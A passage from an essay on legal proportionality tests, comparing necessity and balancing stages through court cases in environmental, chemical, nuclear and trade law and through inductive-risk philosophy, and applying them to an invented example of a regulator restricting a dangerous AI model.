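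But vetted access would have a net benefit of 160. Suspension prevents 10 more units of harm than vetted access and imposes 80 more units of burden. The regulator ruled out vetted access at the necessity stage because it was slightly less effective, and did not reconsider it at the balancing stage, where its low burden would have counted.

This result holds for a wide range of expected harms. Suspension is better than doing nothing if the expected harm is above about 105, but better than vetted access only if it is above 1,600. Between those figures, a regulator that applies the stages in this way will approve suspension even though vetted access would be better.

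Another odd result of separating the stages is that monitoring alone fails the necessity test while suspension passes, even though monitoring alone has a slightly higher net benefit.

Whether suspension passes the necessity test can also depend on an option that nobody should choose. On the more optimistic estimate given earlier, suspension fails the test once someone proposes combining vetted access with monitoring. But that package has a net benefit of 147 (192 prevented at a burden of 45), which is lower than that of vetted access alone. A regulator that compares the net benefits of all the options chooses vetted access whether or not anyone has proposed the package.

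Defenders of the staged test can reply that courts use it to decide what a government may do, not what it would be best to do. The Israeli judges described a "zone of proportionality" within which any measure is lawful. This sensibly leaves elected legislatures some freedom, but it doesn't help a regulator that has to choose one measure. A zone that includes accepting a loss of 80 to prevent a further loss of 10 also seems too wide. The argument for judicial restraint is weaker when an official, rather than a legislature, has made the choice. The German scholar Bernhard Schlink, whom Grimm discusses, wants courts to stop balancing when they review legislation but accepts it when they review the executive.

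Joint comparison also has a weakness, because the ranking depends heavily on the estimate of harm, which officials can inflate. If the expected harm were 20, no restriction would be worth its burden. If it were 2,000, suspension would be better than vetted access by 20. The finding that vetted access is better than monitoring alone holds at every level of harm, which is a good reason to establish such findings first.

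### Bilchitz's moderate necessity test

One way to repair the staged test is to relax the necessity stage. Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, argues that the strict version is both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because a judge can nearly always think of a slightly milder measure. For example, a government that requires health warnings on cigarette packets could instead make the manufacturers help fund a public education campaign, which might work better and would leave the packaging unchanged. A court applying strict necessity might then have to strike down the warnings. When judges avoid such results by asking for less evidence or deferring to the legislature, the test becomes too weak and protects very little, though it still looks strict.

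The strict version is too weak if "equally effective" is taken literally. Germany once banned the sale of puffed-rice sweets that shoppers might mistake for chocolate. The constitutional court held the ban unnecessary because a label would protect them equally well. But some people don't read labels, so the ban must have prevented more mistakes. The court reached a sensible result only by treating "nearly as effective" as "equally effective".

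Bilchitz proposes a moderate test in four steps:

1. The court identifies the feasible alternatives and explains what it counts as feasible.
2. It tries to keep only those that would achieve the aim in a "real and substantial manner". The phrase comes from a Canadian judgment of 2009 about Hutterites, members of a religious community, who objected to having their photographs on driving licences.
3. It estimates roughly how badly each measure would affect the right.
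4. It compares the measures on both effectiveness and impact, and judges whether the government chose the best one.

Vetted access prevents 180 of the 190 units that suspension would, so it easily passes the second step. The regulator then weighs suspension's 10 units of extra protection against its 80 units of extra burden and finds suspension unnecessary.

This brings some balancing into the necessity stage, which is what Grimm warned against. Bilchitz answers that the value judgments were already there. In a 1995 case about whipping juvenile offenders, the South African government argued that it lacked the staff and facilities for other punishments. The Constitutional Court considered which alternatives were actually available, including community service, but also held that the state should provide resources to uphold constitutional values. An AI regulator that rejects vetted access because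 it has nobody to check the applicants makes a similar claim, partly about facts and partly about its budget.

How officials describe their aim also matters. Almost nothing short of suspension will be enough if the aim is to keep every criminal away from this model, but several less restrictive measures might be enough if it is to protect hospitals.

Bilchitz still keeps balancing as a separate stage, because even the best available measure may impose a burden greater than its benefit. Grimm's police-shooting law has this problem, even though no milder measure exists. Vetted access would have it too if the expected harm were only 20, since it would prevent 18 at a burden of 20.

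The weak point of the moderate test is its threshold. If vetted access were impossible, the choice would be between suspension and monitoring alone, and monitoring removes 60% of the danger. Someone would have to decide whether 60% is "real and substantial". If they decide it isn't, the test rules out monitoring before anyone compares net benefits, even though monitoring has a higher net benefit than suspension.

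### Extra gain against extra harm in *Beit Sourik*

The Israeli judges kept the necessity test strict and changed what they compared at the balancing stage. They accepted that the former officers' route would provide less security, so no equally effective alternative existed and the commander's route passed the necessity test. When balancing, they compared the two routes with each other instead of comparing the commander's route with having no fence.

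Around Jebel Muktam, the commander's route would have separated more than 13,000 farmers from thousands of dunams of land (a dunam is a tenth of a hectare) and tens of thousands of trees. The army planned two daytime gates and a system of permits. The Supreme Court of Israel called the difference in security between this route and the former officers' route "minute" compared with the difference for the villagers, and annulled the orders for that section. The commander could adopt the former officers' route or draw another. The Israeli human rights organisation HaMoked reports in *Beit Sourik Village Council et al. v. The Government of Israel* (2004) that the judges voided about 30 of the 40 kilometres disputed in the whole case.

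The judgment distinguishes two ways of balancing. A court can compare a measure's whole advantage with the whole damage it does, or it can compare the measure with an alternative. On the second approach, which the judges call "relative", a measure is disproportionate if giving up a little of its advantage would greatly reduce the damage. In the example above, suspension passes on the first approach because its advantage (190) exceeds its damage (100), but it fails on the relative approach because the alternative would give up only 10 of the advantage and avoid 80 of the damage.

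Bilchitz thinks the court should have reached the same result under necessity, because the alternative route protected Israelis in a real and substantial manner. The commander loses under either approach, but the Israeli method seems the better model for an AI regulator because it keeps the experts' evidence about effectiveness at the necessity stage and leaves the main value judgment to a stage that everyone recognises as a value judgment. The regulator also has to value only the differences between the leading options, rather than weigh all the attacks against all the lost research.

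This method requires more from the experts. To compare differences, the regulator has to know how much safer one measure is, not just which is safer. The judges deferred to the commander on which route was safer, but they themselves described the difference as minute. Its size seems to be as much a military question as its direction. Testers advising an AI regulator should therefore estimate the difference in safety and say how uncertain they are. Their estimate may not have to be very precise. With an expected harm of 200, vetted access remains better than suspension as long as it removes more than 55% of the danger.

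### The parallel debate about defensive harm

Philosophers of self-defence and war have had a similar argument. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar (2012) lists four conditions they generally accept for justified defensive force. The defender must face an unjustified threat, and there must be some reason to prefer the defender's interests to the attacker's. The force must be proportionate to the threat and necessary to avert it. "Proportionate" here corresponds roughly to the balancing stage.

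On the usual account, a defender judges proportionality by comparing the force with letting the attack happen, and necessity by comparing the force with other ways of preventing the attack. Killing a would-be murderer is proportionate, but it is unnecessary if the victim could lock the door instead. Killing a pickpocket is disproportionate even if it is the only way to keep a wallet.

The distinction is less clear if the milder defence is slightly less reliable. If shooting an attacker gives the victim a 95% chance of survival and pepper spray gives 90%, then on a strict reading the victim may shoot, because nothing milder is as safe. Lazar instead weighs the extra harm to the attacker against the extra safety for the victim, given the defender's evidence. How much the harm counts can depend on how responsible the attacker is for the threat, so the additional five percentage points might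 justify shooting a murderer but not someone who attacks because of an innocent mistake. This is close to both Bilchitz's test and the relative approach in *Beit Sourik*.

If necessity works like this, proportionality may seem redundant, because a full comparison of the defender's options already includes letting the attack happen, just as the table above includes a row for no restriction. One reason to keep the two conditions separate is that they address different complaints. The pickpocket's family can object that a wallet is not worth a life, while the family of the man behind the unlocked door can object only that nobody had to shoot him.

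McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, notes that traditional just war theory applies both necessity and proportionality twice, to the war as a whole and to each act within it. A bombing can be disproportionate even if the war is justified. AI regulation has similar levels. A licensing law may be worth its burden even if a particular suspension under it is not, and the regulator cannot defend that suspension by citing the benefits of the whole law.

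Another dispute is over what to compare a war with. One proposal is to compare it with whatever the state would most probably have done instead. Applied to AI, this would make it easier for an agency to justify a harsh measure if it refused to consider milder ones. If the regulator would otherwise have required vetted access, suspension adds 10 units of protection for 80 units of burden and fails. If the regulator would otherwise have done nothing, the same suspension adds 190 units of protection for 100 units of burden and passes. Comparing the suspension with the best available alternative avoids this problem.

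The analogy with self-defence is limited. An attacker has usually done something that weakens his claim not to be harmed, but most people who lose access to a suspended model have done nothing wrong and are more like bystanders. A defender's right to favour his own safety over an attacker's is therefore a poor argument for imposing heavy burdens on these users for a small gain in protection.

### An experiment with legal experts

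Grimm's claim that separate stages discipline judgment is partly about how people think, so researchers can test it. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, surveyed 331 Israeli legal experts in the summer of 2013. Half were law graduates studying for a master's degree, and the rest worked in the public and private sectors.

Each expert read one of 16 versions of a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza, assigned at random. The researchers varied the goal, from punishing past attacks to preventing a severe one by targeting senior figures. They also varied the threat to rights. In the most troubling version, the target was a car in a city, and the plan did not mention whether soldiers could capture the suspects instead. In the least troubling, capture was impossible and the target was a motorcycle outside the city.

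The experts answered four yes-or-no questions about the plan: whether its goal was worthy, whether it would be effective, whether it kept infringements of rights to a minimum, and whether its benefit was in adequate proportion to the harm. They then rated its overall proportionality from 1 to 6. The researchers derived three verdicts from each person's answers: one from the fourth question (balancing) alone, one that required a yes to all four, and one from the overall rating.

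Experts were about 20 percentage points more likely to approve a preventive strike than a punitive one, and moving the car out of the city raised approval by about 24 points. But telling them that the attack to be prevented was severe made no detectable difference, which is surprising because the size of the harm should matter a great deal in balancing.

The estimated chance of approval also varied with politics, from 91% for hawks to 78% for people in the centre and 52% for doves. Hawks and doves responded to the facts in much the same way, but hawks were more likely to approve to begin with.

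The estimated chance of approval was 76% on the balancing question alone and 80% on the overall rating. For the full set of questions, the article gives 45%, but it also gives a drop of 24 points from the balancing question, which would leave 52%. On either figure, the full test was stricter than balancing alone, as it had to be, because passing it requires a yes to all four questions, including balancing.

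The full test did not make the verdicts more sensitive to the facts or weaken the influence of politics. The link between politics and verdicts was slightly stronger under the full test, but the evidence for a difference was weak. This counts against the hope that going through the stages makes a decision neutral.

The experiment is much weaker evidence against separating necessity from balancing. Everyone answered the same questions in the same order and gave an overall rating only after the four staged questions. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues had no second group that judged the plan without the stages, so they could not measure how the stages affected people's reasoning. Each expert also judged only one plan, so the experiment did not test whether people choose better when they compare several measures side by side. Targeted killing is also an unusually political subject in Israel, and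 the researchers suggest that preferences may matter less in more mundane fields.

One comparison suggests that formal stages affect outcomes. About 80% of the overall verdicts were favourable, but only about half of the experts answered yes to every question, so more than a quarter must have called a plan proportionate after faulting it at some stage. Many lawyers seem to treat a failed stage as one consideration among others unless a rule makes it decisive.

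Steiner, Netzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022) compared the two tests in *Necessity or balancing* and found that policy decisions protected rights more when people considered whether a less restrictive measure existed than when they weighed benefit against harm. This supports keeping an explicit search for alternatives, although a decision that protects rights more is not always better. Asking about alternatives does harm if it leads officials to reject a suspension that was worth its burden.

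The search for alternatives can also begin long before a case reaches court. Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan note that policy analysts already consider several distinct options, which serves the purpose of the necessity test, and they recommend making the effect on rights a compulsory criterion. An AI regulator that followed this advice would have to compare suspension with vetted access while the comparison could still change its decision.

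## How environmental, chemical, nuclear and trade law divide the stages

Officials who regulate air pollution, chemicals, nuclear power and food imports have for decades had to answer the same questions an AI regulator would face. The laws they apply differ most over when officials may first consider cost. Several forbid considering it at all when deciding whether something is dangerous, and their record is useful evidence on whether an AI regulator should follow the same rule.

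### Air-quality limits

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set limits for common pollutants that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". The agency estimates the highest concentration that public health can tolerate, sets the limit lower to leave a margin, and reviews the limit every five years. When it tightened the limits for ozone and fine particles in 1997, companies and several states objected that it had ignored the cost.

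In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the EPA must ignore cost when it sets national air quality standards. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that cost could so easily cancel the conclusions drawn from health effects that Congress would have mentioned cost if it had wanted officials to consider it. The challengers pointed out that an expensive rule can itself damage health, for instance by closing factories and impoverishing their workers. Scalia agreed, but thought Congress had dealt with this at a later stage. States can consider cost when they decide which polluters must cut emissions, and the EPA can give polluted areas more time to meet the standards.

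Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, added a practical defence. Congress wanted to force industry to invent cleaner technology, and nobody can reliably estimate the cost of technology that does not exist yet. Arguments over such estimates could delay a standard for years. Opponents of the 1970 limits on car emissions had warned that the limits could destroy the industry, but the catalytic converter then greatly reduced emissions without doing so.

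Even with cost excluded, science alone could not settle the standard. Ozone and fine particles do some harm at any concentration above zero, so the health evidence provides no obvious place to set the limit. Breyer thought the EPA could consider which risks people ordinarily tolerate, since they call football equipment safe but would never accept the same level of risk from drinking water. An official who privately finds a limit too expensive can therefore call the remaining risk tolerable without mentioning cost. The Supreme Court said that proof the EPA had secretly considered costs would be grounds for striking down a standard, but such proof would be hard to find.

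### Power plants and the cost of a first decision

A different part of the same Act lets the EPA regulate mercury and other hazardous emissions from power plants only if it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary". The EPA made that finding because the emissions were dangerous, controls were available, and other rules would not remove all of the danger. It refused to consider cost in making the finding, and left it for the later decision about how strict the limits should be.

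The justices held five to four in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) that this was unreasonable. Scalia, again writing for the majority, thought that "appropriate" covered far more than protecting public health. The EPA had estimated that its rule would cost power plants $9.6 billion a year, against $4 to $6 million in quantifiable benefits from reducing the hazardous pollutants. The agency had to consider cost before deciding to regulate, though the justices did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis.

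The government replied that it could consider cost later. Scalia compared this to deciding to buy a Ferrari without thinking about the price, because the buyer plans to consider it when choosing the sound system. Once the EPA decided to regulate, it had to impose minimum standards based on the cleanest 12% of plants, regardless of cost, so that first decision committed plants to most of the expense.

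Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the EPA had considered cost repeatedly while designing the rule. The agency's full analysis also counted the benefits of cutting other pollutants, such as soot, which raised total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year, including up to 11,000 fewer premature deaths. On those figures, the rule was well worth its cost, but the EPA lost because it had left cost out of the first step.

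The rule stayed in force while the EPA reconsidered. In 2016 the agency found that regulation was appropriate even after considering cost. It reversed that finding in 2020, under a new administration, and restored it in 2023. Much of the disagreement was over whether to count the benefits of reducing the other pollutants, a question that considering cost earlier made explicit but did not settle.

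### The asbestos ban of 1989

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 combined the questions even more closely. If a chemical presented an "unreasonable risk", the EPA had to protect people adequately against it "using the least burdensome requirements". In 1989, after about ten years of work, the agency banned almost all uses of asbestos, which causes cancer. The Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

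The Fifth Circuit judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. They objected mainly that the EPA had compared only two situations, no further regulation and a complete ban. It had not worked out how many lives a milder rule would save, or at what cost, and it had refused to compare the ban with workplaces that used the best available controls. The court told the EPA to start with the least burdensome option and work upwards, calculating the costs and benefits of each, and to choose a ban only if nothing milder would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

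The judges also criticised the EPA for counting only the lives that the ban would save over 13 years and treating any saved later as "unquantified benefits", although asbestos diseases often take decades to appear. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $128 to $227 million, or $43 to $76 million per life. The judges held that unquantified benefits could tip the balance in a close case but could not justify a ban however high its cost. That ruling was fair for asbestos, because the EPA could have estimated the later deaths.

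According to Rothschild (2024), the Act was long considered ineffective after this defeat, and the EPA did not try to ban another chemical under it. The judges had sent the rule back for more analysis, which the agency could have done. But ten years had not been enough to ban a notorious carcinogen, so the prospects for less familiar chemicals were poor. Looking for milder measures is sensible, but requiring a regulator to calculate the costs and benefits of every option can stop it from acting at all.

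### Chemicals since 2016

Congress deleted the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016 and split the decision into two stages. The EPA now first determines, without considering cost, whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If it does, the U.S. Code's *Prioritization, risk evaluation, and regulation of chemical substances and mixtures* requires the agency to restrict the chemical "to the extent necessary" to remove that risk. At this second stage, the EPA considers economic consequences and, if the restriction would largely prevent a use, whether feasible alternatives exist.

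In March 2024 the EPA used the new law to ban several uses of chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still in use in the United States. Industry associations sued because they thought the rule was too strict, and unions and health groups sued because they thought it was too weak. In June 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider parts of the ban because workplace protections might be enough. After an outcry, it dropped that plan within weeks (Star Tribune, *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban*, 2025).

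The Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges on 19 November 2026 because no challenger had produced enough evidence that the rule injured it or its members (National Law Review, *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*). The rule therefore remains in force, 35 years after the first ban failed. But no court has decided whether it is lawful, so its survival is weak evidence that the two-stage design works.

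Two months earlier, on 15 September, a different panel of the same court had given that design a real test in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. It threw out the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, together with the danger finding behind it. The National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* describes how that finding had changed. In 2020 the EPA had assessed 53 uses separately and found an unreasonable risk in 47 of them. In 2022 it replaced these with a single finding for the whole chemical, and stopped assuming that workers wear protective equipment, which it wanted to consider later, when choosing restrictions.

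The judges rejected both changes. The EPA had to assess each use, and if the evidence showed that workers wore protective equipment, it had to take that into account in its danger finding. The judges also held that the agency had not shown that a near-total ban was necessary and had not seriously considered feasible alternatives.

The Fifth Circuit's most far-reaching conclusion concerned the word "unreasonable". The EPA had asked the judges to defer to its scientists, but they held that unreasonable risk is "not a factual finding but a prudential baseline set by the statute" (quoted in Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*). The baseline must leave room for some risk. On this view, the EPA had come too close to a precautionary rule, for example by basing its short-term exposure limit for methylene chloride largely on one study of twelve people.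 That limit was 16 parts per million, while the workplace safety regulator allows 125.

Excluding cost therefore moved the argument to an earlier stage. If officials can't use the low cost of avoiding a risk to show that it is unreasonable, they need some other reason, and Congress did not set a numerical threshold. The ruling is already affecting the regulation of other chemicals. The EPA has asked another appeals court to pause a case about the solvent trichloroethylene until the end of December while it decides how to respond.

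Courts can also review a finding of danger less strictly. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's listing of two "forever chemicals", PFOA and PFOS, under the law on cleaning up contaminated sites. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS*, the agency did not have to be certain that a release would cause substantial danger, but the risk had to be "serious and real, not hypothesized".

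### Nuclear power

The US Atomic Energy Act requires adequate protection of public health and safety, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must ensure it regardless of cost. The Commission may consider cost only when deciding whether to require more protection than that. This division emerged from a dispute about "backfits", which are changes the Commission orders at plants it has already licensed.

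Before 1985, the commission's staff often raised safety concerns that power companies felt they had to address to get approval. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that the commission had not analysed the benefits and costs of the resulting changes in detail, and later found that some had not improved safety. A new rule in 1985 therefore required the benefits of a backfit to justify its cost.

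The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the new rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), arguing that the commission could never consider cost. The D.C. Circuit did not go that far, but it struck down the rule for allowing officials to consider cost even in deciding what adequate protection required. The commission rewrote the rule in 1988. Under its guidelines, cost plays no part in ensuring, defining or redefining adequate protection, or in making plants comply with existing requirements. Any other backfit must increase safety substantially, and by enough to justify the expense. The same court upheld this version in 1989.

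The commission applied both halves of the rule after the Fukushima accident of 2011. It treated plans for coping with a long loss of power as part of adequate protection, so plants had to prepare them regardless of cost. But in 2014 it declined to make plants move spent fuel out of cooling pools sooner, because the extra safety would not justify the expense.

The commission has no general formula for where adequate protection ends. It decides case by case, using engineering judgment, and the D.C. Circuit has accepted this. Officials therefore have a reason to call an expensive measure part of adequate protection if they favour it, or an extra if they oppose it.

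### Health measures in trade law

Governments can use disease control as a pretext for shielding their farmers from foreign competition. A World Trade Organization agreement, in force since 1995, therefore limits import restrictions imposed on grounds of food safety or animal and plant health. Each state chooses its own level of protection, which may be zero risk, and must then base its measure on a risk assessment. The measure fails the agreement's necessity test if another reasonably available measure would achieve the chosen level of protection and restrict trade significantly less.

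This changes what "equally effective" means. An alternative only has to reach the chosen level, even if the challenged measure protects people more. In the earlier invented example, suspension removed 95% of the danger and vetted access 90%. If a government accepts no more than 10% of the original danger, vetted access is enough and suspension is unnecessary. If it accepts no more than 5%, only suspension is enough. The government no longer has to argue whether the five-point difference is negligible, because it answered that question when it chose the level.

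A government could get around the necessity test by leaving its level of protection vague. In a 1998 ruling on Australia's ban on fresh salmon, which Canada had challenged, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a state must define its level precisely enough for judges to apply the test, and that if it does not, they may infer the level from the measure itself. The Appellate Body also faulted Australia for inconsistency, because it kept out salmon but admitted bait herring and live ornamental fish that posed at least as great a risk of disease.

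A state can fail the necessity test even when it sets its own level of protection. India used to ban poultry products from any country that reported certain kinds of bird flu. The United States objected that India could have banned only products from the affected areas, and in 2015 the Appellate Body upheld a finding that this would have met India's level of protection.

Trade law has no separate balancing stage. If a state has sincerely chosen a very high level of protection and only a ban will achieve it, judges do not ask whether the last bit of safety is worth the lost trade. Grimm's police-shooting example shows the problem with omitting this stage.

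### The designs side by side

| Regime | What officials decide first | Cost at that point | Where cost enters otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-quality limits | The level that protects public health | Excluded | State plans and deadlines |
| Power-plant emissions | Whether regulation is appropriate and necessary | Required | Again when setting stricter limits |
| Chemicals, 1976 law | The least burdensome adequate response to an unreasonable risk | Required for every option | – |
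| Chemicals since 2016 | Whether the risk is unreasonable | Excluded | Choice of restriction |
| Nuclear power | What adequate protection requires | Excluded | Improvements beyond that |
| Health measures in trade | The level of protection | Left largely to the state | Choice among measures that reach the level |

These histories are not a controlled comparison, because the regimes cover different dangers and political appointees changed the EPA's position several times in the cases above. But air and nuclear regulation has excluded cost from the danger finding for decades, so the practice is at least workable.

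### Which parts would work for AI models

The reason for excluding cost applies to AI too. Whether a model can complete an attack on a simulated network doesn't depend on how much its customers would lose if a government shut it down. A tester who knows the commercial stakes may be tempted to interpret an ambiguous result in the way that avoids a shutdown.

But regulators can safely leave cost out of the danger finding only if the finding does not itself impose most of the burden. States have years to find cheap ways of meeting an air-quality limit, but an order against a hosted model can take effect the same day. If a finding of danger automatically suspended the model, regulators would have no later stage at which to consider the researchers and hospitals that lose it, which is the Ferrari problem from *Michigan*. One solution is to let the finding trigger only light duties, such as further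 tests or tighter security, and to make suspension a separate decision.

Numerical limits like those in air regulation would work poorly for AI models. A given concentration of ozone means the same thing in every city, but thresholds based on training compute and on perplexity have both missed strong models. Reviewing the limits every five years would also be far too slow for models that rivals can match within months.

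The 1976 chemicals law would be even worse. The benefit of preventing an unprecedented catastrophe is almost entirely unquantified, and under *Corrosion Proof Fittings* unquantified benefits can decide only close cases. Suppose suspending a model would cost its users $2 billion and prevent $200 million in ordinary hacking losses, but the regulator is mainly worried about an attack on the power grid whose probability nobody can estimate. A court that followed the 1991 ruling would probably overturn the suspension, however serious that worry was. Unlike the EPA, the regulator could not fix this by extending its calculation by a few decades.

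The methylene chloride ruling raises an immediate question for AI regulators, which is whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. Refusals and monitoring resemble a worker's protective equipment, so by the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, regulators should count them in the finding of danger if evidence shows that they work in practice. This seems right for a hosted model but not for an open one, whose users can remove the safeguards. Assessing every use separately is less practical for AI. Methylene chloride had 53 uses, but nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, so the regulator would have to examine particular paths to harm and try to restrict only the capabilities and users involved.

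Nuclear law's division between a mandatory minimum and extra measures required only when they are worth the cost could also work for AI. A regulator might require developers to protect a dangerous model's weights against theft at any cost, but require more monitoring only where the benefit justifies the expense. The commission's power to redefine adequate protection is useful when the evidence changes quickly. But its engineers have decades of experience with reactors, while officials judging a new model have little to draw on and could put almost anything into the minimum. The backfits before 1985 are also a warning about informal pressure, because companies complied even though nobody had checked whether the changes made plants safer. Similar pressure may have delayed GPT-5.6.

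Trade law seems to be the most useful starting point, because a state can describe its level of protection in words when it cannot measure the risk. For example, it could decide that no publicly available model should enable someone without training to break into a hospital's network. The regulator can then ask whether vetted access achieves that. The duty to be consistent, which is also part of the European Commission's version of the precautionary principle, would carry over too. The regulator would still need to add a balancing stage, because otherwise a government could justify any restriction by choosing a high enough level of protection.

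The WTO agreement also allows provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient, provided that the state seeks more evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. In a 1999 case about Japanese tests on imported fruit, the Appellate Body held that about four years was too long, partly because the missing information was fairly easy to collect. Testers can run a new model through a cyber range in days or weeks, so by the same reasoning a provisional suspension should come up for review within weeks.

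## Where value judgments enter and who should make them

The Fifth Circuit held that deciding whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable takes more than facts. The same is true of deciding whether an AI model is dangerous enough to restrict. Testers can estimate how often a model completes an attack, but someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on how bad each possible mistake would be.

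### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a factual claim where either error can have bad consequences. Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but Richard Rudner had already made the central argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses that no amount of evidence can verify completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

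Other philosophers had pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and have human biases. Rudner thought these arguments too weak, because a critic could reply that such choices come before the science and that good scientists try to suppress their biases. His own argument applies even to a perfectly impartial scientist. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

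Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence may be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so if the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, it will mislead one of them. If it reports a probability instead, each can decide according to what is at stake.

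Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and so has made a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including hypotheses about probabilities. He admitted that Rudner's objection was one of the weightiest difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view bears little resemblance to ordinary science, since textbooks on electricity print Maxwell's equations without attaching probabilities to them.

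Later philosophers have tried to defend Rudner's conclusion with other arguments. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but maintains that scientists who advise governments still have to make value judgments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

### Douglas on the rat livers

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, made a more practical objection to Jeffrey, arguing that value judgments affect the evidence before anyone can calculate a probability from it. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the study. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times (for the original study, for the EPA in 1980 and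 for the paper industry in 1990) and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review used a new classification system meant to make these judgments clearer, but they still disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the review.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, which exposes the public to more dioxin. Calling them all cancerous will raise false alarms and burden industry with needless rules. Pathologists have to classify each slide one way or the other, and their choice affects every probability that a statistician later derives from the counts.

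Hiding which rats received dioxin solves the problem only if borderline cases are equally common among treated and untreated rats. Here most borderline cases came from rats given the two higher doses, and other liver damage revealed which rats those were. People who grade AI tests have a similar problem, because the hard cases will mostly come from the strongest models, whose transcripts may be easy to recognise.

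In her 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Douglas argues that when scientists assess evidence, their values may play an indirect role by influencing how much evidence they demand. She rules out a direct role, in which values count as evidence themselves, so scientists may not believe a claim just because they would like it to be true. She also exempts work where errors could hardly affect anyone outside the field, such as research on the coherence of atom beams. Tests of frontier AI models are clearly not in that category.

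Her argument limits Jeffrey's proposal but doesn't defeat it. Testers can report how the result depends on their choices. For example, they might report a 3% probability of danger if they count borderline runs as failures and 7% if they count them as successes. An official with different values can then see whether those choices matter.

### When the evidence is strong enough to act

Suppose that restricting a model which turns out to be safe costs C, and failing to restrict one which turns out to be dangerous costs L. Correct decisions cost nothing on this scale. If the probability of danger is p, restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of pL. Restricting it is better if

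pL > (1 − p)C,

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L).

This applies the rule Jeffrey used, which is to choose the action with the highest expected value. If L is 9 times C, the regulator should restrict the model when the probability of danger exceeds 10%. If L is 99 times C, the threshold is 1%.

Two regulators may therefore agree from the same test results that the probability of danger is 5%, and rightly reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how bad it would be to restrict a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. A regulator with a threshold of 10% will restrict up to nine harmless models to stop one dangerous one, and a regulator with a threshold of 1% will restrict up to 99.

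Part of this disagreement may still be about facts. For instance, L depends on how many hospitals run outdated software, which the regulators can look up. Both would also benefit from more testing. At a probability of 5%, the cautious regulator restricts the model and has an expected loss from error of 0.95C, while the other does not restrict it and has an expected loss of 0.45C. A test that settled the matter would be worth up to that amount to each regulator, so they might agree to pay for it even though they disagree about what to do in the meantime.

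The threshold also depends on which restriction the regulator is considering. In the earlier invented figures, suspension removes 95% of the danger at a burden of 100, and vetted access removes 90% at a burden of 20. Suppose that an unrestricted dangerous model would do harm of 2,000, that a safe one would do none, and that users bear the burden either way.

| Choice | Worthwhile if the probability of danger exceeds |
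|---|---|
| Vetted access instead of no restriction | 1.1% |
| Suspension instead of no restriction | 5.3% |
| Suspension instead of vetted access | 80% |

On these figures, the probability needed to call the model "dangerous" depends on the decision being made. A 10% probability easily justifies vetted access. It would also justify suspension if the only alternative were to do nothing, but vetted access is the better choice. This supports Jeffrey's advice to testers, because an official who hears only that a model is dangerous may assume that the evidence supports the harshest measure.

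The formula is less useful for extreme harms. If L is a million times C, the threshold is about one in a million, and no test of an AI model can measure a probability that small. A regulator might instead use the minimax rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It would then restrict the model whenever L is greater than C, whatever the tests showed. Jeffrey thought this rule far too pessimistic for general use because it treats nature as a hostile opponent. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right, but regretted that nobody had explained when. His objection is a little weaker for hacking, since criminals really are hostile and will look for whatever the tests missed.

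### Value judgments in an AI decision

A regulator makes several value judgments before it compares a probability with a threshold, including which harms to test for. Neither the June executive order, with its cyber benchmark, nor Anthropic's draft bill would catch a model whose main danger was that it helped a government monitor its critics. There may be good reasons for the omission, such as the lack of a reliable test, but then easily measured harms will get more attention than more important ones.

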